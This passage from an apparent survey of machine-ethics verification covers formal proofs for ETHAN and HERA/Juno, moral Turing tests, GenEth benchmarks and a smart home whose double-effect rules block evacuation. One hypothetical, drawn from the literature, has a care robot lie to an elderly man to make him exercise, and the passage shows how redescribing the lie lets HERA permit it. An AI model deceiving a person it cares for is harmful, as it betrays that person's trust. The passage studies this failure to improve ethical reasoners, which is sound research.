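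The prototype study gives an example in which the agent's manoeuvres may fail. Another aircraft approaches an uncrewed aircraft head-on. The uncrewed aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2). An emergency landing breaks the low-flying rule (rank 2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and another aircraft (rank 4). Returning to base risks only a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). The agent turns left, and if the intruder matches that turn too, it returns to base.

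AJPF explored every order in which these plans might succeed or fail, with the intruder free to appear or vanish at any moment. Dennis and colleagues proved one statement for each of the four principles. The statement for collisions with aircraft was

$$\Box\big(B\,\textit{concern}(\varphi_4) \to B\,\textit{others\_violate}([\varphi_4])\big)$$

Here $\Box$ means "always", $B$ means "the agent believes" and $\varphi_4$ is the principle against hitting aircraft. So whenever the agent selects a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every plan it has not yet tried carries the same risk. The other three statements have the same form, but each uses a list of principles at least as serious as the one violated.

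Together, these four statements are weaker than ETHAN's own rule. After the left turn has failed, two plans remain, and both risk a collision with an aircraft. ETHAN prefers returning to base because the emergency landing would violate two more principles. But a faulty agent that chose the emergency landing would still satisfy all four statements, since returning to base also violates the most serious principle. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, so an engineer has to include them to rule out this kind of fault.

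### A robot governed by Asimov's laws

The aircraft existed only in software, but Bremner and colleagues worked with real robots. They describe their robot controller as the first of this kind whose ethical reasoning had been formally verified. They used two small humanoid NAO robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with one dangerous object and one safe one. One robot played the part of a human who does not know which object is dangerous. The other had an "ethical layer" between the software that proposes tasks, such as walking to an object, and the software that turns a task into movements.

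The ethical layer has four modules and runs about once a second. A Simulation Module predicts the result of each proposed task, including where the human will go, and an Ethical Decision Module compares the results. If every proposed task would leave the human too close to danger, a Planner Module suggests three points where the robot could step into the human's path. The planner is needed because a robot that can only veto tasks would stand still while someone walked into danger, and Asimov's first law forbids allowing harm through inaction. A recorder called an ethical black box logs the beliefs, rules and comparisons behind each decision.

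Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws because the laws are simple and famous, though the researchers do not regard them as a workable code of ethics. The module uses each law to compare two tasks. Under the first, a task is better if it leaves the human farther from danger. Under the second, it is better if it takes the robot closer to where the human has ordered it to go. Under the third, it is better if it keeps the robot farther from danger. The module applies the second law only if the tasks tie under the first, and the third only if they tie again. Walking distance or waiting time settles any remaining tie.

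Whether two tasks count as equal depends on thresholds. In most of the experiments, two tasks counted as equally safe if both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. The thresholds stop small changes in the sensor readings from altering the robot's behaviour. They also matter ethically, because without them the robot would disobey an order just to keep the human one centimetre farther from the object.

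In one experiment, the human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object and began walking there too. The robot first moved to intercept the human, who stopped. Once the human was no longer at risk, the robot went to the object as ordered. In another trial, the order alone sent the robot into danger, because obedience outranks self-preservation.

For the proof, AJPF ran the decision module on its own, after an automatic translation from Python into Java. The environment supplied no distances. For each pair of tasks and each law, it supplied one of three answers: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. AJPF went through all the combinations, 27 for a single pair under three laws even before the tie-breaking rules. Write $t_1 \prec_{hd} t_2$ for "task 1 is better than task 2 as regards danger to the human", $\prec_{ro}$ for the same comparison on the robot's orders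 and $\prec_{rd}$ for danger to the robot. The team proved a property for each law:

- First law: if the robot chooses task 1, task 2 is not better for the human.
- Second law: if it chooses task 1 although task 2 fits its orders better, then task 1 is better for the human.
- Third law: if it chooses task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, then task 1 is better for the human or fits its orders better.

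In symbols, the property for the third law is

$$\Box\big(\textit{chosen}(t_1) \land t_2 \prec_{rd} t_1 \;\to\; t_1 \prec_{hd} t_2 \lor t_1 \prec_{ro} t_2\big)$$

Together, these three properties make up the least-worst property for Asimov's ranking. For example, the robot may be ordered to approach the dangerous object while the human stands still. The human is equally safe whether the robot goes there or to the safe object. Going to the dangerous object fits the order better, but going to the safe object is safer for the robot. The module chooses the dangerous object, and the third-law property holds because the order justifies the choice. If a programmer had mistakenly put the third law ahead of the second, the robot would go to the safe object, and the second-law property would fail because the robot would be disobeying without making the human any safer.

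With two tasks, AJPF proved each of the three properties in under a minute. With three tasks, each proof took about three days, and the team also had to assume that the comparisons are transitive (if task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, then task 1 is better than task 3).

The paper's formula for the first law reverses the two tasks. Given the paper's definition of the symbol, the formula would forbid the robot from choosing the task that is better for the human. AJPF would have rejected a correct program if it had checked that formula, so the error is probably only in the printed version. But if a wrong formula had happened to be true of the program, the check would have passed, and the engineers would have believed they had proved the property they intended.

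### A faithful reasoner with a bad ranking

Dennis and Fisher say that the team in the robot study verified that the program followed the preferences they had given it, but did not validate those preferences against the values of the people concerned. In the aircraft study, too, humans choose the principles and their order, while the agent chooses its own actions.

The prototype paper on ETHAN accidentally illustrates the difference. An uncrewed aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. Turning left may damage the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (2), turning right may damage the aircraft (1) and hit a member of staff (3), and continuing straight may hit a crewed aircraft crossing the runway (4). The paper reports that the uncrewed aircraft turns left. But the program listing for this case reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the uncrewed aircraft and 1 to hitting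 the crewed one, although another listing in the paper gives the high numbers to collisions.

Suppose an engineer copied the reversed listing into a real aircraft. Continuing straight on would now carry a single violation of rank 1, the mildest, while either turn would carry one of rank 4. The aircraft would therefore drive into the crewed one. AJPF would still confirm the least-worst property, because every alternative would be worse by that ranking. A scenario property stating that the aircraft must not continue towards a crewed aircraft if it can turn left would expose the error.

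Other doubtful rankings can also pass this kind of check. In ETHAN's general list, damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging property. In the specific lists for the brake failure and the low-fuel landing, damage to the aircraft ranks lowest, below airport hardware and objects on the ground. There may be a good reason, since broken runway lights endanger other pilots, but the paper does not give one. If an engineer swapped damage to the aircraft with the next rank up in either list, the aircraft would still turn left and land on the road. A scenario property about those choices would therefore hold with either order, so checking it would not show which order is right.

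According to Dennis and colleagues, ETHAN also considers only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly. A field with one person at its far edge therefore gets the same label as a field with a crowd in the middle. Because harm to people ranks highest in the landing case, the aircraft would accept almost certain damage to the power lines to avoid a slight risk to that one person. People would disagree about whether this is the right choice, but the proofs do not depend on the answer.

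Dennis and Fisher would also like to use scenario properties after deployment. If a machine learns its users' preferences and stores them as explicit rules, it could check the new rules against a set of standard scenarios and warn people when the result conflicts with ordinary ethics. They present their two classes as first steps and ask other researchers to work out more systematically which properties a reasoner should have. Somebody also has to decide which scenarios to include and which answers to count as correct.

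## The view that verdicts should be tested, whatever the reasoning

Scenario properties need answers that people accept as correct. Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue in *GenEth* that ethicists can often supply them. Ethicists who defend rival theories still agree about many particular cases. The Andersons expect this agreement in areas where machines are likely to work, such as healthcare, assisted driving, and search and rescue, partly because people agree more readily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another. If they are right, a tester can compare a machine's verdicts with the agreed answers without choosing a theory.

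The tester doesn't have to read the machine's code either, so the same questions work for a commercial product whose maker keeps the design secret.

The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This limits the tests to cases with agreed answers, but some machines, like the aircraft short of fuel, can't hand the decision back to a person.

### The moral Turing test

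In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test, the questioners talk only about morality, and the machine passes if they can't identify it more often than they would by guessing.

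One problem is that judges may recognize a machine because it behaves better than a person. Allen and his co-authors therefore described a comparative version. Judges read accounts of what a human and a machine did, without clues to which is which, and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't pick it more often than the human. But a machine can pass while doing things that are plainly wrong, as long as people do them about as often.

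The two versions can give different results for the same machine. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations by humans and by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, without telling them the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. But when asked which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the original kind of test, possibly because its answers seemed too good to be a person's.

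The participants judged what GPT-4 wrote about other people's conduct, and GPT-4 did not have to act. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the versions of the test measure how well a machine talks about morality, when morality is mainly about action. A robot could discuss patients' rights well and still give a patient the wrong medicine.

### The ethical Turing test

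The Andersons' ethical Turing test compares a machine's answers with an ethicist's, without requiring the machine to imitate a human. Each chooses the better of two actions in the same dilemma, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, deciding whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

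The five ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. On every question, most of the five agreed with the system. They disagreed most about refused treatment, where the Andersons think people are less likely to use a machine anyway.

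These figures are encouraging but are weak evidence of how GenEth would handle new situations, because 17 of the 28 questions were cases from which it had learned its principles. GenEth always fits its training cases, so on those questions the test measures only whether other ethicists share the judgements it was trained on. The Andersons also expect to improve the score by rewording questions to make the relevant ethical features clearer. This could remove misunderstandings, but it could also steer the ethicists towards the features that GenEth uses.

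The driving principle shows what a short test can miss. GenEth scores two actions on each of five duties, such as staying in lane and preventing imminent harm to people, and compares the scores. From six cases, it learned a principle with five conditions. An action that meets any one of them counts as at least as good as the other action. One condition is that the action does better at staying in lane, and another is that it does better at preventing harm.

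By this principle, staying in lane and hitting a pedestrian is as good as leaving the lane and hitting nobody, because the first action meets the condition about lanes and the second meets the condition about harm. These two duties didn't conflict in any of the eight driving questions. The Andersons acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and they expect more cases to refine it.

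### The search for shared benchmarks

The Andersons wrote their own questions for their own system, so their 88% can't be compared with anyone else's score. A benchmark, a shared set of test cases, would allow comparison. In *Cake, death, and trolleys*, Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) asked which ethical dilemmas would suit a benchmark and distinguished three kinds.

On this view, dilemmas from moral philosophy, such as the trolley problem, are the least useful test cases. Philosophers designed them to expose weaknesses in theories, and nobody expects a deployed machine to compare theories. Common-sense dilemmas are easy for people but not for machines. For example, a machine choosing between baking its user a cake and killing him has no preference for the cake until somebody programs or trains it to have one. These cases have undisputed answers, so they can show whether a machine has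 basic ethical competence.

Machine ethics dilemmas are those that arise only when a machine makes the decision. Suppose a lorry can override its driver when people are in its path, to stop terrorists from driving into crowds. Hijackers could then stop any such lorry by standing in front of it. Bjørgen and colleagues think that a machine's choices in such cases can indicate which values it implements, even when its workings are secret. But these cases have no agreed answer, so a benchmark made of them describes a machine's ethics without grading it.

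A prototype online repository collected machine ethics dilemmas from the literature. Each record can hold a description of the dilemma, a version in logic, the possible actions and the duties involved, but has no separate field for the accepted answer. The repository depended on volunteers to add cases and a moderator to remove duplicates, though the field had few researchers.

Seven years later, Dennis told a workshop audience that machine ethics still had few standard examples, no widely expected benchmarks and no standard properties that a system should have. She said this makes it hard to evaluate or compare claims that a program reasons ethically. She proposed collecting examples under headings such as privacy, trade-offs between values, choices between people, animals and property, and justified rule-breaking. The examples, she said, should eventually also cover complications such as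 uncertainty and the need to plan ahead.

### Testing rules against an expert model

Verdict tests can also be combined with checks on the rules. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) does this for a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It decides based on the risk of physical harm to her, which it estimates from the severity of her illness and her mental condition.

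The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, an illness might be "highly severe" to degree 0.9. Each rule also has a certainty factor, which expresses how confident the experts are in it. The program calculates a conclusion's degree of truth by multiplying the lowest degree among the rule's conditions by the certainty factor.

For verification, Dyoub and Lisi look only at the structure of the rules. They break the rules down into 12 simple ones and draw these as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions as the rules fire. They follow the tokens to look for gaps, contradictions, loops and redundant rules, and find none.

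The robot failed validation, which compared its rules with a reference model built with medical experts. The experts had included a third factor, the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. If the immediate risk is low but the long-term consequences are medium or high, the experts want the robot to try again later, whereas the original robot would have accepted the refusal.

Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor and rule and then ran two checks. In the first, the illness was highly severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition was bad to degree 0.8. The experts wanted "the risk is high" to be true to a degree above 0.7, and the model gave 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the second, a patient in good mental condition had a moderately severe illness and faced medium long-term consequences. The experts wanted "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but the model gave only 0.64, so Dyoub and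 Lisi concluded that the model still contained errors.

The experts' expected answer may be wrong instead. By this stage the model had the same rules and certainty factors as the experts, so their rules don't produce the number they expected. Dyoub and Lisi also left out the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8. Including it would lower the result to about 0.51. The study is a small demonstration, with one case and two numerical checks, and they had programmed only the part that estimates risk. But it shows that a tester has to validate the expected answers as well as the machine.

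### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even with a perfect answer key, a machine may give the right answers by accident, as the aircraft program that adds up ranks does until the road is closed. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that a test based on imitation leaves room for deception and poor reasoning. They would rather designers build systems that represent their norms explicitly, so that engineers can verify how the systems decide.

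*The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) defends a behavioural test as a good sufficient test of whether an AI acts morally, though a machine that fails might still act morally in some other way. The best reply to Arnold and Scheutz is probably that bad reasoning matters to the people affected only if it eventually leads to a bad decision, and a wide enough test would include such a decision. A tester who had also tried the aircraft with the road closed would have caught the faulty program. People also judge one another mostly by conduct, and there may be no other way to judge a machine whose reasoning nobody can read.

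This reply is sound if the test covers a wide enough range of situations. But a tester will find the fault only if she includes a closed road, by luck or foresight, and her chance of doing so depends on how many situations she tries and how she chooses them. Someone who can read the program that adds ranks will see the fault without having to think of that situation.

### What a sample can establish

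Suppose a machine decides wrongly in a fraction $p$ of the situations it will meet. If a tester draws $n$ of these situations independently and at random, the probability that she sees no failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is about 0.049, so a machine that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. If a machine passes them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. In general the bound is roughly $3/n$, so she would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

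By this measure the ethical Turing test was very small. On each of the 11 questions that GenEth had not seen in training, most of the ethicists agreed with it. Even if the Andersons had drawn those questions at random from real use, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 24%.

The calculation also depends on how the tester chooses the situations. If she rewords one dilemma 300 times, she has run something closer to one test than to 300. If she corrects the program after a failure and repeats the same questions, a perfect score no longer supports the bound, because she has fitted the program to those questions.

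Rare emergencies are a more serious problem. Suppose a smart home has a fire on one evening in 10,000. A random sample of 300 evenings has a 97% chance of including no fire, so a house that never evacuates anyone will almost certainly pass. The bound is still correct, since the house fails on far fewer than 1% of evenings, but people die on those evenings. The tester can simulate 300 fires instead, but she will only learn about fires like the ones she simulated, and she has to think of testing for fires in the first place.

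### What an exhaustive search adds

If a model is small enough, a program can check every combination of inputs. Dyoub and Lisi's original robot has three labels for severity and three for mental condition, and its rules assign a risk level to each of the nine combinations. Adding the third factor makes 27. If a program checks all 27, including the rare ones, and finds no wrong action, the model contains none, and the result needs no confidence level.

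The Andersons' driving principle is also small enough to search completely. The ranges of scores in their six cases allow 18,225 combinations of differences between two actions, and a computer can go through them almost instantly. An engineer could require that an action that does worse at preventing harm never counts as equally good merely because it keeps the car in lane. The search would return the pedestrian case as a counterexample, even though nobody had thought to ask about it.

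However, a search covers only the distinctions in the model. Dyoub and Lisi's first version had no entry for long-term consequences, so it treated a patient who could safely skip a pill today and a patient who would suffer for it years later as the same case. Searching all nine combinations could not have separated them, but a trial with real patients might have, because patients differ in ways that the modeller left out.

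## When approved rules and sound reasoning give the wrong decision

Dyoub and Lisi's care robot went wrong because its rules left out a relevant factor. A reasoner can also go wrong when every rule looks sensible and the program applies the rules correctly. Dennis and Fisher found an example while developing a reasoner for a smart home. If a fire broke out at night, the reasoner would neither turn on the lights nor evacuate the residents. They argue from this case that stakeholders' approval of the rules cannot replace verification.

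The reasoner ran on Juno, which Dennis and colleagues presented in 2021. Juno puts the HERA library (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) inside the MCAPL framework so that AJPF can check it. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) explains that HERA evaluates an action against several ethical principles, partly because more people are likely to accept an action that passes several of them. If the principles disagree, a robot can pause and ask a human. The team used the principle of double effect for the house that would not evacuate.

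### The model of the house

The house can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher give four causal rules:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe is worth 10. The encoding also specifies each action's intended consequence. For turning on the lights, it is that the lights are on, and for an evacuation attempt, it is that people leave.

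This example is a simplified version of the team's model, and it has gaps. Dennis and Fisher require exactly one causal rule for each consequence but give none for danger in the house, and they use daylight in a rule without declaring it as a variable. Calculating what the house will do requires three assumptions: a fire causes danger, as in the version Dennis showed in a lecture (*Verifiable Machine Ethics*, 2023); daylight is a background fact; and every unstated utility is 0. The results of this calculation are not in Dennis and Fisher's paper. They hold for the printed example but may not hold for the full program, which the MCAPL Project distributes.

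### Causes and conditions

HERA decides what causes what by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let $F$ be the causal rules and $w$ the situation after the house has chosen an option. Then $x$ is a but-for cause of $y$, written $x \leadsto y$, if both hold and $y$ would not hold without $x$:

$$F,w \models x, \qquad F,w \models y, \qquad (F,w)_{\neg x} \models \neg y$$

The last part describes an intervention. To find out whether the lights are a cause of safety when the house both turns them on and attempts an evacuation, the program works as follows:

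1. It confirms that the lights are on and that people are safe.
2. It sets "the lights are on" to false and removes the rule that would make it true again.
3. It applies the remaining rules. It is night, so nobody can see, and therefore nobody leaves. There is a fire, so nobody is safe.

Without the lights there is no safety, so the lights are a but-for cause of it.

The program then checks an action $a$ against five conditions. In the formulas, $u$ is utility and $I$ is the list of intended consequences:

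- **Act:** the action itself is not bad, $u(a) \ge 0$.
- **Intention:** no intended consequence is bad. If $(a,c) \in I$, then $u(c) \ge 0$.
- **Aim:** at least one intended consequence is good. For some $c$, $(a,c) \in I$ and $u(c) > 0$.
- **Means:** no bad consequence is a cause of a good one. There are no $x$ and $y$ with $x \leadsto y$, $u(x) < 0$ and $u(y) > 0$.
- **Balance:** the utilities of the consequences add up to more than 0.

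These are the conditions as Lindner and colleagues wrote them and as Dennis and Fisher describe them in words, but two of Dennis and Fisher's formulas are stricter. Their formula for intention requires every intended consequence to be good, which would rule out neutral ones, and their formula for means also forbids a bad cause of a neutral effect.

The two balances also include different consequences. Lindner and colleagues add up only those that the action causes, while Dennis and Fisher add up all those that hold. On a day without a fire, people are safe whatever the house does, so Dennis and Fisher's formula adds 10 to the balance of even a pointless act.

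### Four options and no permitted action

Dennis and Fisher's definition allows only one action at a time, but they report that Juno also considered doing both and doing neither. If "both" inherits the intentions of each action, the results at night with a fire are:

| Option | What happens | Total utility | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nobody leaves and nobody is safe | 0 | Aim, balance |
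| Lights only | People can see but stay in the house | −1 | Intention, aim, balance |
| Evacuation attempt only | Nobody can see, so nobody leaves | 0 | Aim, balance |
| Lights and evacuation attempt | Everyone leaves and is safe | 9 | Intention, aim, means |

A utilitarian reasoner would choose the last option, since 9 is the highest total. Double effect forbids it, because the lights are bad (−1) and are a cause of something good (10). A trace could include this reason, and every step would be correct.

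The aim condition fails for a different reason, one that would prevent evacuation even in daylight. By day, an evacuation attempt succeeds without the lights and has a total utility of 10. But its only intended consequence is that people leave, which has no stated utility. If that consequence is worth 0, the attempt has no good intended consequence and evacuation is forbidden. If safety is added to the intended consequences of an evacuation attempt, the daytime evacuation passes every condition, but the night-time one still fails the conditions on intention and means.

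Juno already had a way to avoid this gap. In 2021, Dennis and colleagues found that users struggled to specify the goals of each action because doing so required a good grasp of the causal rules. They therefore let users list general goals for the whole system, such as safety, and Juno treated any listed goal that an action caused as a goal of that action. The Kantian reasoner used these goals. If an engineer applied the same method to double effect, safety would count as intended whenever the house brought it about.

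### Two explanations of the refusal

Dennis and her co-authors have explained the case in two ways. In the position paper by Nallur and colleagues, Dennis says that double effect forbids an action if any of its intended consequences is harmful. The engineer must therefore ensure that the house treats the use of electricity as either unintended or harmless. In her 2023 lecture, Dennis summarises the principle similarly, as requiring a positive balance and no bad intentions, and does not mention means. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher instead attribute the wrong decision to the means condition, saying that the lights are a bad means to a good end.

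Both explanations fit the printed model, since the combined option fails on intention and on means, but they suggest different corrections. Suppose an engineer accepts the explanation about intention and changes only the list of intentions, so that the purpose of turning on the lights is to let people see. Dennis and Fisher use this as an example of an intended consequence when they define the model. The list then includes nothing bad, but the lights still carry a penalty of 1 and are still a cause of safety. The means condition fails as before, and the house still doesn't evacuate.

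Treating electricity use as harmless removes both obstacles. If having the lights on has a utility of 0, the combined option totals 10 and, once safety is an intended consequence, passes all five conditions. But somebody gave the lights a negative utility so that the house would save electricity, and changing it to 0 removes that incentive.

The fault also affects evenings without a fire. In Dennis's lecture, people being able to see is worth 2 in some contexts. Turning on a light in the evening would then total 1, but the light would again be a bad means to a good end. Under the full set of conditions, the house could never turn on a light to help somebody see. Residents would probably notice this on the first evening. The lecture also assigns −1 to people leaving the house. Leaving is what makes them safe, so it is also a bad means to a good end, and the house could not evacuate them even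 by day. The 2021 model avoids this problem because the small negative value of leaving becomes 0 during a fire.

Residents asked to approve the encoding would have few objections. Electricity has a small cost, safety matters far more, and people need light to find their way out. The ban on bad means also sounds reasonable on its own. Dennis and Fisher admit they had not fully understood how it would apply, and they think many people without training in formal reasoning would miss this too. Once the problem was known, the team that built Juno still could not agree on a solution.

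### Which properties would reveal the fault

The safety property that Dennis and colleagues proved in 2021 addresses this situation directly:

$$\Box\big(B(\textit{fire}) \Rightarrow \Diamond D(\textit{evacuate})\big)$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $D$ means that the agent has attempted an action. So whenever the house believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate. AJPF proved this for a utilitarian agent and a Kantian agent, for every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them. The goal of an evacuation is the residents' safety, which benefits them, so the Kantian reasoner does not veto it.

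The 2021 proof did not cover an agent that reasons by double effect. The property would fail for the printed model because, if it stays night and the fire continues, the house never has a permitted way to evacuate. A model checker would return this run as a counterexample, and an engineer could see from it that something was wrong without knowing double effect's rule against bad means.

But a house could satisfy the property and still leave people in danger. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so if the model guaranteed that morning always comes, a house that waited for daylight would satisfy it. The property also requires only an attempt to evacuate. In the 2024 model, an attempt in the dark gets nobody out, but it would still satisfy the property. A better property would require the house to attempt the evacuation at once and to make sure that people can see.

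Another property that Dennis and colleagues derive from Juno's design would not reveal the fault at all. They show that Juno performs an action only if HERA has judged it permissible:

$$\textit{performed}(a) \land a \neq \textit{do\_nothing} \;\Rightarrow\; \textit{permissible}(a)$$

The exception is necessary because Juno does nothing by default when HERA rejects every action. With this exception, the property rules out forbidden actions but not a failure to act. A house that does nothing during the fire satisfies the property. Even a broken reasoner that rejected every action in every situation would satisfy it.

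Work on HERA treats inaction in several ways. Lindner and colleagues mark double effect as "not applicable" to refraining, because refraining has no direct consequences in their models. They note that refraining never directly causes harm, though it might let harm happen. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, a poster on an earlier smart home, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018) call refraining the correct choice under double effect. The house considers turning on a video game to keep a child quiet while the mother wraps Christmas presents or watches television. The game is bad for the child, so the house may not use it as a means, and doing nothing has very little downside for the family.

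In a fire, people can die if the house does nothing. If an engineer removed the exception and judged inaction by the same conditions as every other option, inaction would fail the conditions on aim and balance. The property would then fail too, with a night when there is a fire as the counterexample. The engineer would know that the rules permit nothing in that case, though the house would still need something to do.

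### Moving the harm downstream

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards a different correction, which treats electricity use as a consequence of the lights being on. The engineer would add the consequence "electricity is used", which holds if the lights are on, and move the −1 from the lights to that consequence. The smart home example from 2021 already attached the negative value to electricity use instead of the lights.

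When there is a fire at night, turning on the lights and evacuating still totals 10 − 1 = 9. The lights are a cause of safety, but they are now neutral. Using electricity is bad, but it causes nothing else in the model. If the program sets it to false and changes nothing else, the lights stay on and people still get out. The means condition is therefore met, and the intention condition is met too. The aim condition is met only if the engineer also makes safety an intended consequence, so the proposed correction is not enough by itself for the model as printed.

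The rule that electricity is used if the lights are on is open to a physical objection. A lamp shines because current flows through it, so an engineer could equally well write that the lights are on if electricity is used. Electricity then becomes a cause of the light and so of safety, and the house again decides against evacuation. Both versions predict the same events whenever the house operates its own lights, and they differ only in what would happen under an intervention that never occurs in the house. The residents' lives still depend on which version the engineer chooses.

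The correction would also permit the lie in Lindner and colleagues' example of a robot that is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. He is unmotivated, so the robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. Mr Smith believes it, starts exercising and becomes healthy. His false belief is worth −1 and his health 5. HERA forbids the lie because the false belief is a bad means to his health.

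A modeller could split the false belief in two, as Dennis and Fisher split the lights. "Mr Smith believes the robot will go to the junkyard" is worth 0 and leads him to exercise. "Mr Smith is deceived" is worth −1 and follows from that belief, but causes nothing. The total is 5 − 1 = 4, the robot intends only his health, and no bad consequence causes a good one. HERA would then permit the lie, although the robot tells the same story and Mr Smith is still deceived.

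### The closeness problem

The same difficulty, which philosophers call the closeness problem, arose for double effect long before anyone programmed it. In an example of Philippa Foot's, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, recounts that Foot used the case to show how ridiculous one version of the principle would be. On that version, the trapped people could say they intended only to blow the man to pieces and that his death was a side effect.

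Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the worry that what seems to be an intended bad effect often turns out to be a neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. The corrected lights and the redescribed lie both fit this pattern. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that the principle becomes "limitlessly permissive" if only what is strictly necessary for the goal counts as an intended means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

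So an engineer who wants the house to use its lights without letting the care robot lie needs some other difference between the cases, such as how serious the harm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that surgeons amputate limbs to save lives and dentists probe for pain to find its source. Plausible versions of the principle allow this, but HERA's means condition forbids even the smallest harm as a means. The engineer could restrict the condition to grave harms such as death.

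A numerical limit would not do this reliably with HERA's published utilities. The utility is −1 for the lights in the smart home, for the false belief in the care robot's model, and for the death of the person on the side track in Lindner and colleagues' trolley model. These numbers are meaningful only relative to others in the same model, so the engineer would have to put all harms on a common scale or mark the grave ones separately.

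A more promising difference is who is affected. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) reformulates the principle so that it counts against any choice that involves directly intending to affect someone in a way that will harm them, even if the harm is not intended. Pruss (2020) illustrates this answer with a doctor who crushes the skull of a fetus. The doctor might claim to intend only the crushing, not the death, but the crushing is an intended harm that the doctor foresees will lead to death, so this claim does not excuse the act.

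Quinn's version gives sensible answers in both machine cases. The lying robot needs Mr Smith to believe its story, so it deliberately affects him in a way that leaves him deceived, however the engineer divides up the belief. The house uses its lamps to light the stairs. Even if generating the electricity pollutes someone's air, the house doesn't need to involve that person to provide the light.

HERA already has some of the information that such a rule would require, because its Kantian reasoner uses a list of which consequences affect which people, for better or worse. An engineer could forbid an option if its goal depends on affecting a person in a way that leads to harm for that person. Somebody would still have to record that the false belief affects Mr Smith, since the program cannot determine this itself. Quinn's principle allows harm of this kind but demands a larger benefit to justify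 it, so the engineer would also have to decide how much larger.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for a means, which deletes the things involved in a bad effect, is harder to evade by redescribing the means. Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley can't pass the test by claiming that only the man's body was needed, because the program deletes the man either way. But the test can also condemn genuine side effects, because it goes wrong when two effects involve the same thing. If a medicine cures a patient and makes her slightly sick, deleting her removes the cure as well, so the test counts the sickness as a means to the cure. For the smart home, the result depends on whether the engineer has included the fact that lamps need electricity. If so, deleting the electricity leaves everyone in the dark, and Dennis and Fisher's correction fails.

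### When either of two causes would have been enough

HERA's test can also miss a bad means without any redescription, because the but-for test does not count an event as a cause if something else would have produced the same result. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of an agent who shoots a patient who has also been poisoned. The patient would have died without the shot, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death. Only the combined statement "the agent shot the patient or the patient was poisoned" is a but-for cause.

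The smart home example can produce the same effect with two lamps. The utilities are unchanged, so each lamp has a utility of −1, and safety is the only intended consequence. If the house turns on one lamp and evacuates, the lamp is a bad means and double effect forbids the option. If it turns on two lamps, neither is a but-for cause of anyone being able to see, because either alone would give enough light. The total utility is then 10 − 2 = 8 and every condition is met, so the house may evacuate its residents if it wastes electricity on a second lamp.

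Lindner and Bentzen's combined statement, "the first lamp is on or the second lamp is on", does not help here. It is a but-for cause of safety, but HERA does not define utilities for statements with "or", so the means condition cannot classify this cause as bad.

In a more serious example from Lindner and colleagues, a boat will sink under the weight of four people unless the crew throws the biggest one overboard. He will die either way, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and HERA permits it under double effect. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) argues that a machine needs a definition of causation that can handle such cases because they are common in real life, for example when several sources contribute to pollution. Halpern, whose work HERA draws on, has developed more elaborate definitions, but Lindner and colleagues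 left them out because they considered them unnecessary for their examples.

A better definition might establish that the crew caused the man's death, but that alone would not make HERA forbid the act. In the model, the boat stays afloat because the crew throws him out, and his death does not help keep it afloat. His death is therefore still a side effect, for the same reason as the death of the man in the cave.

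## What happens as rules and models grow

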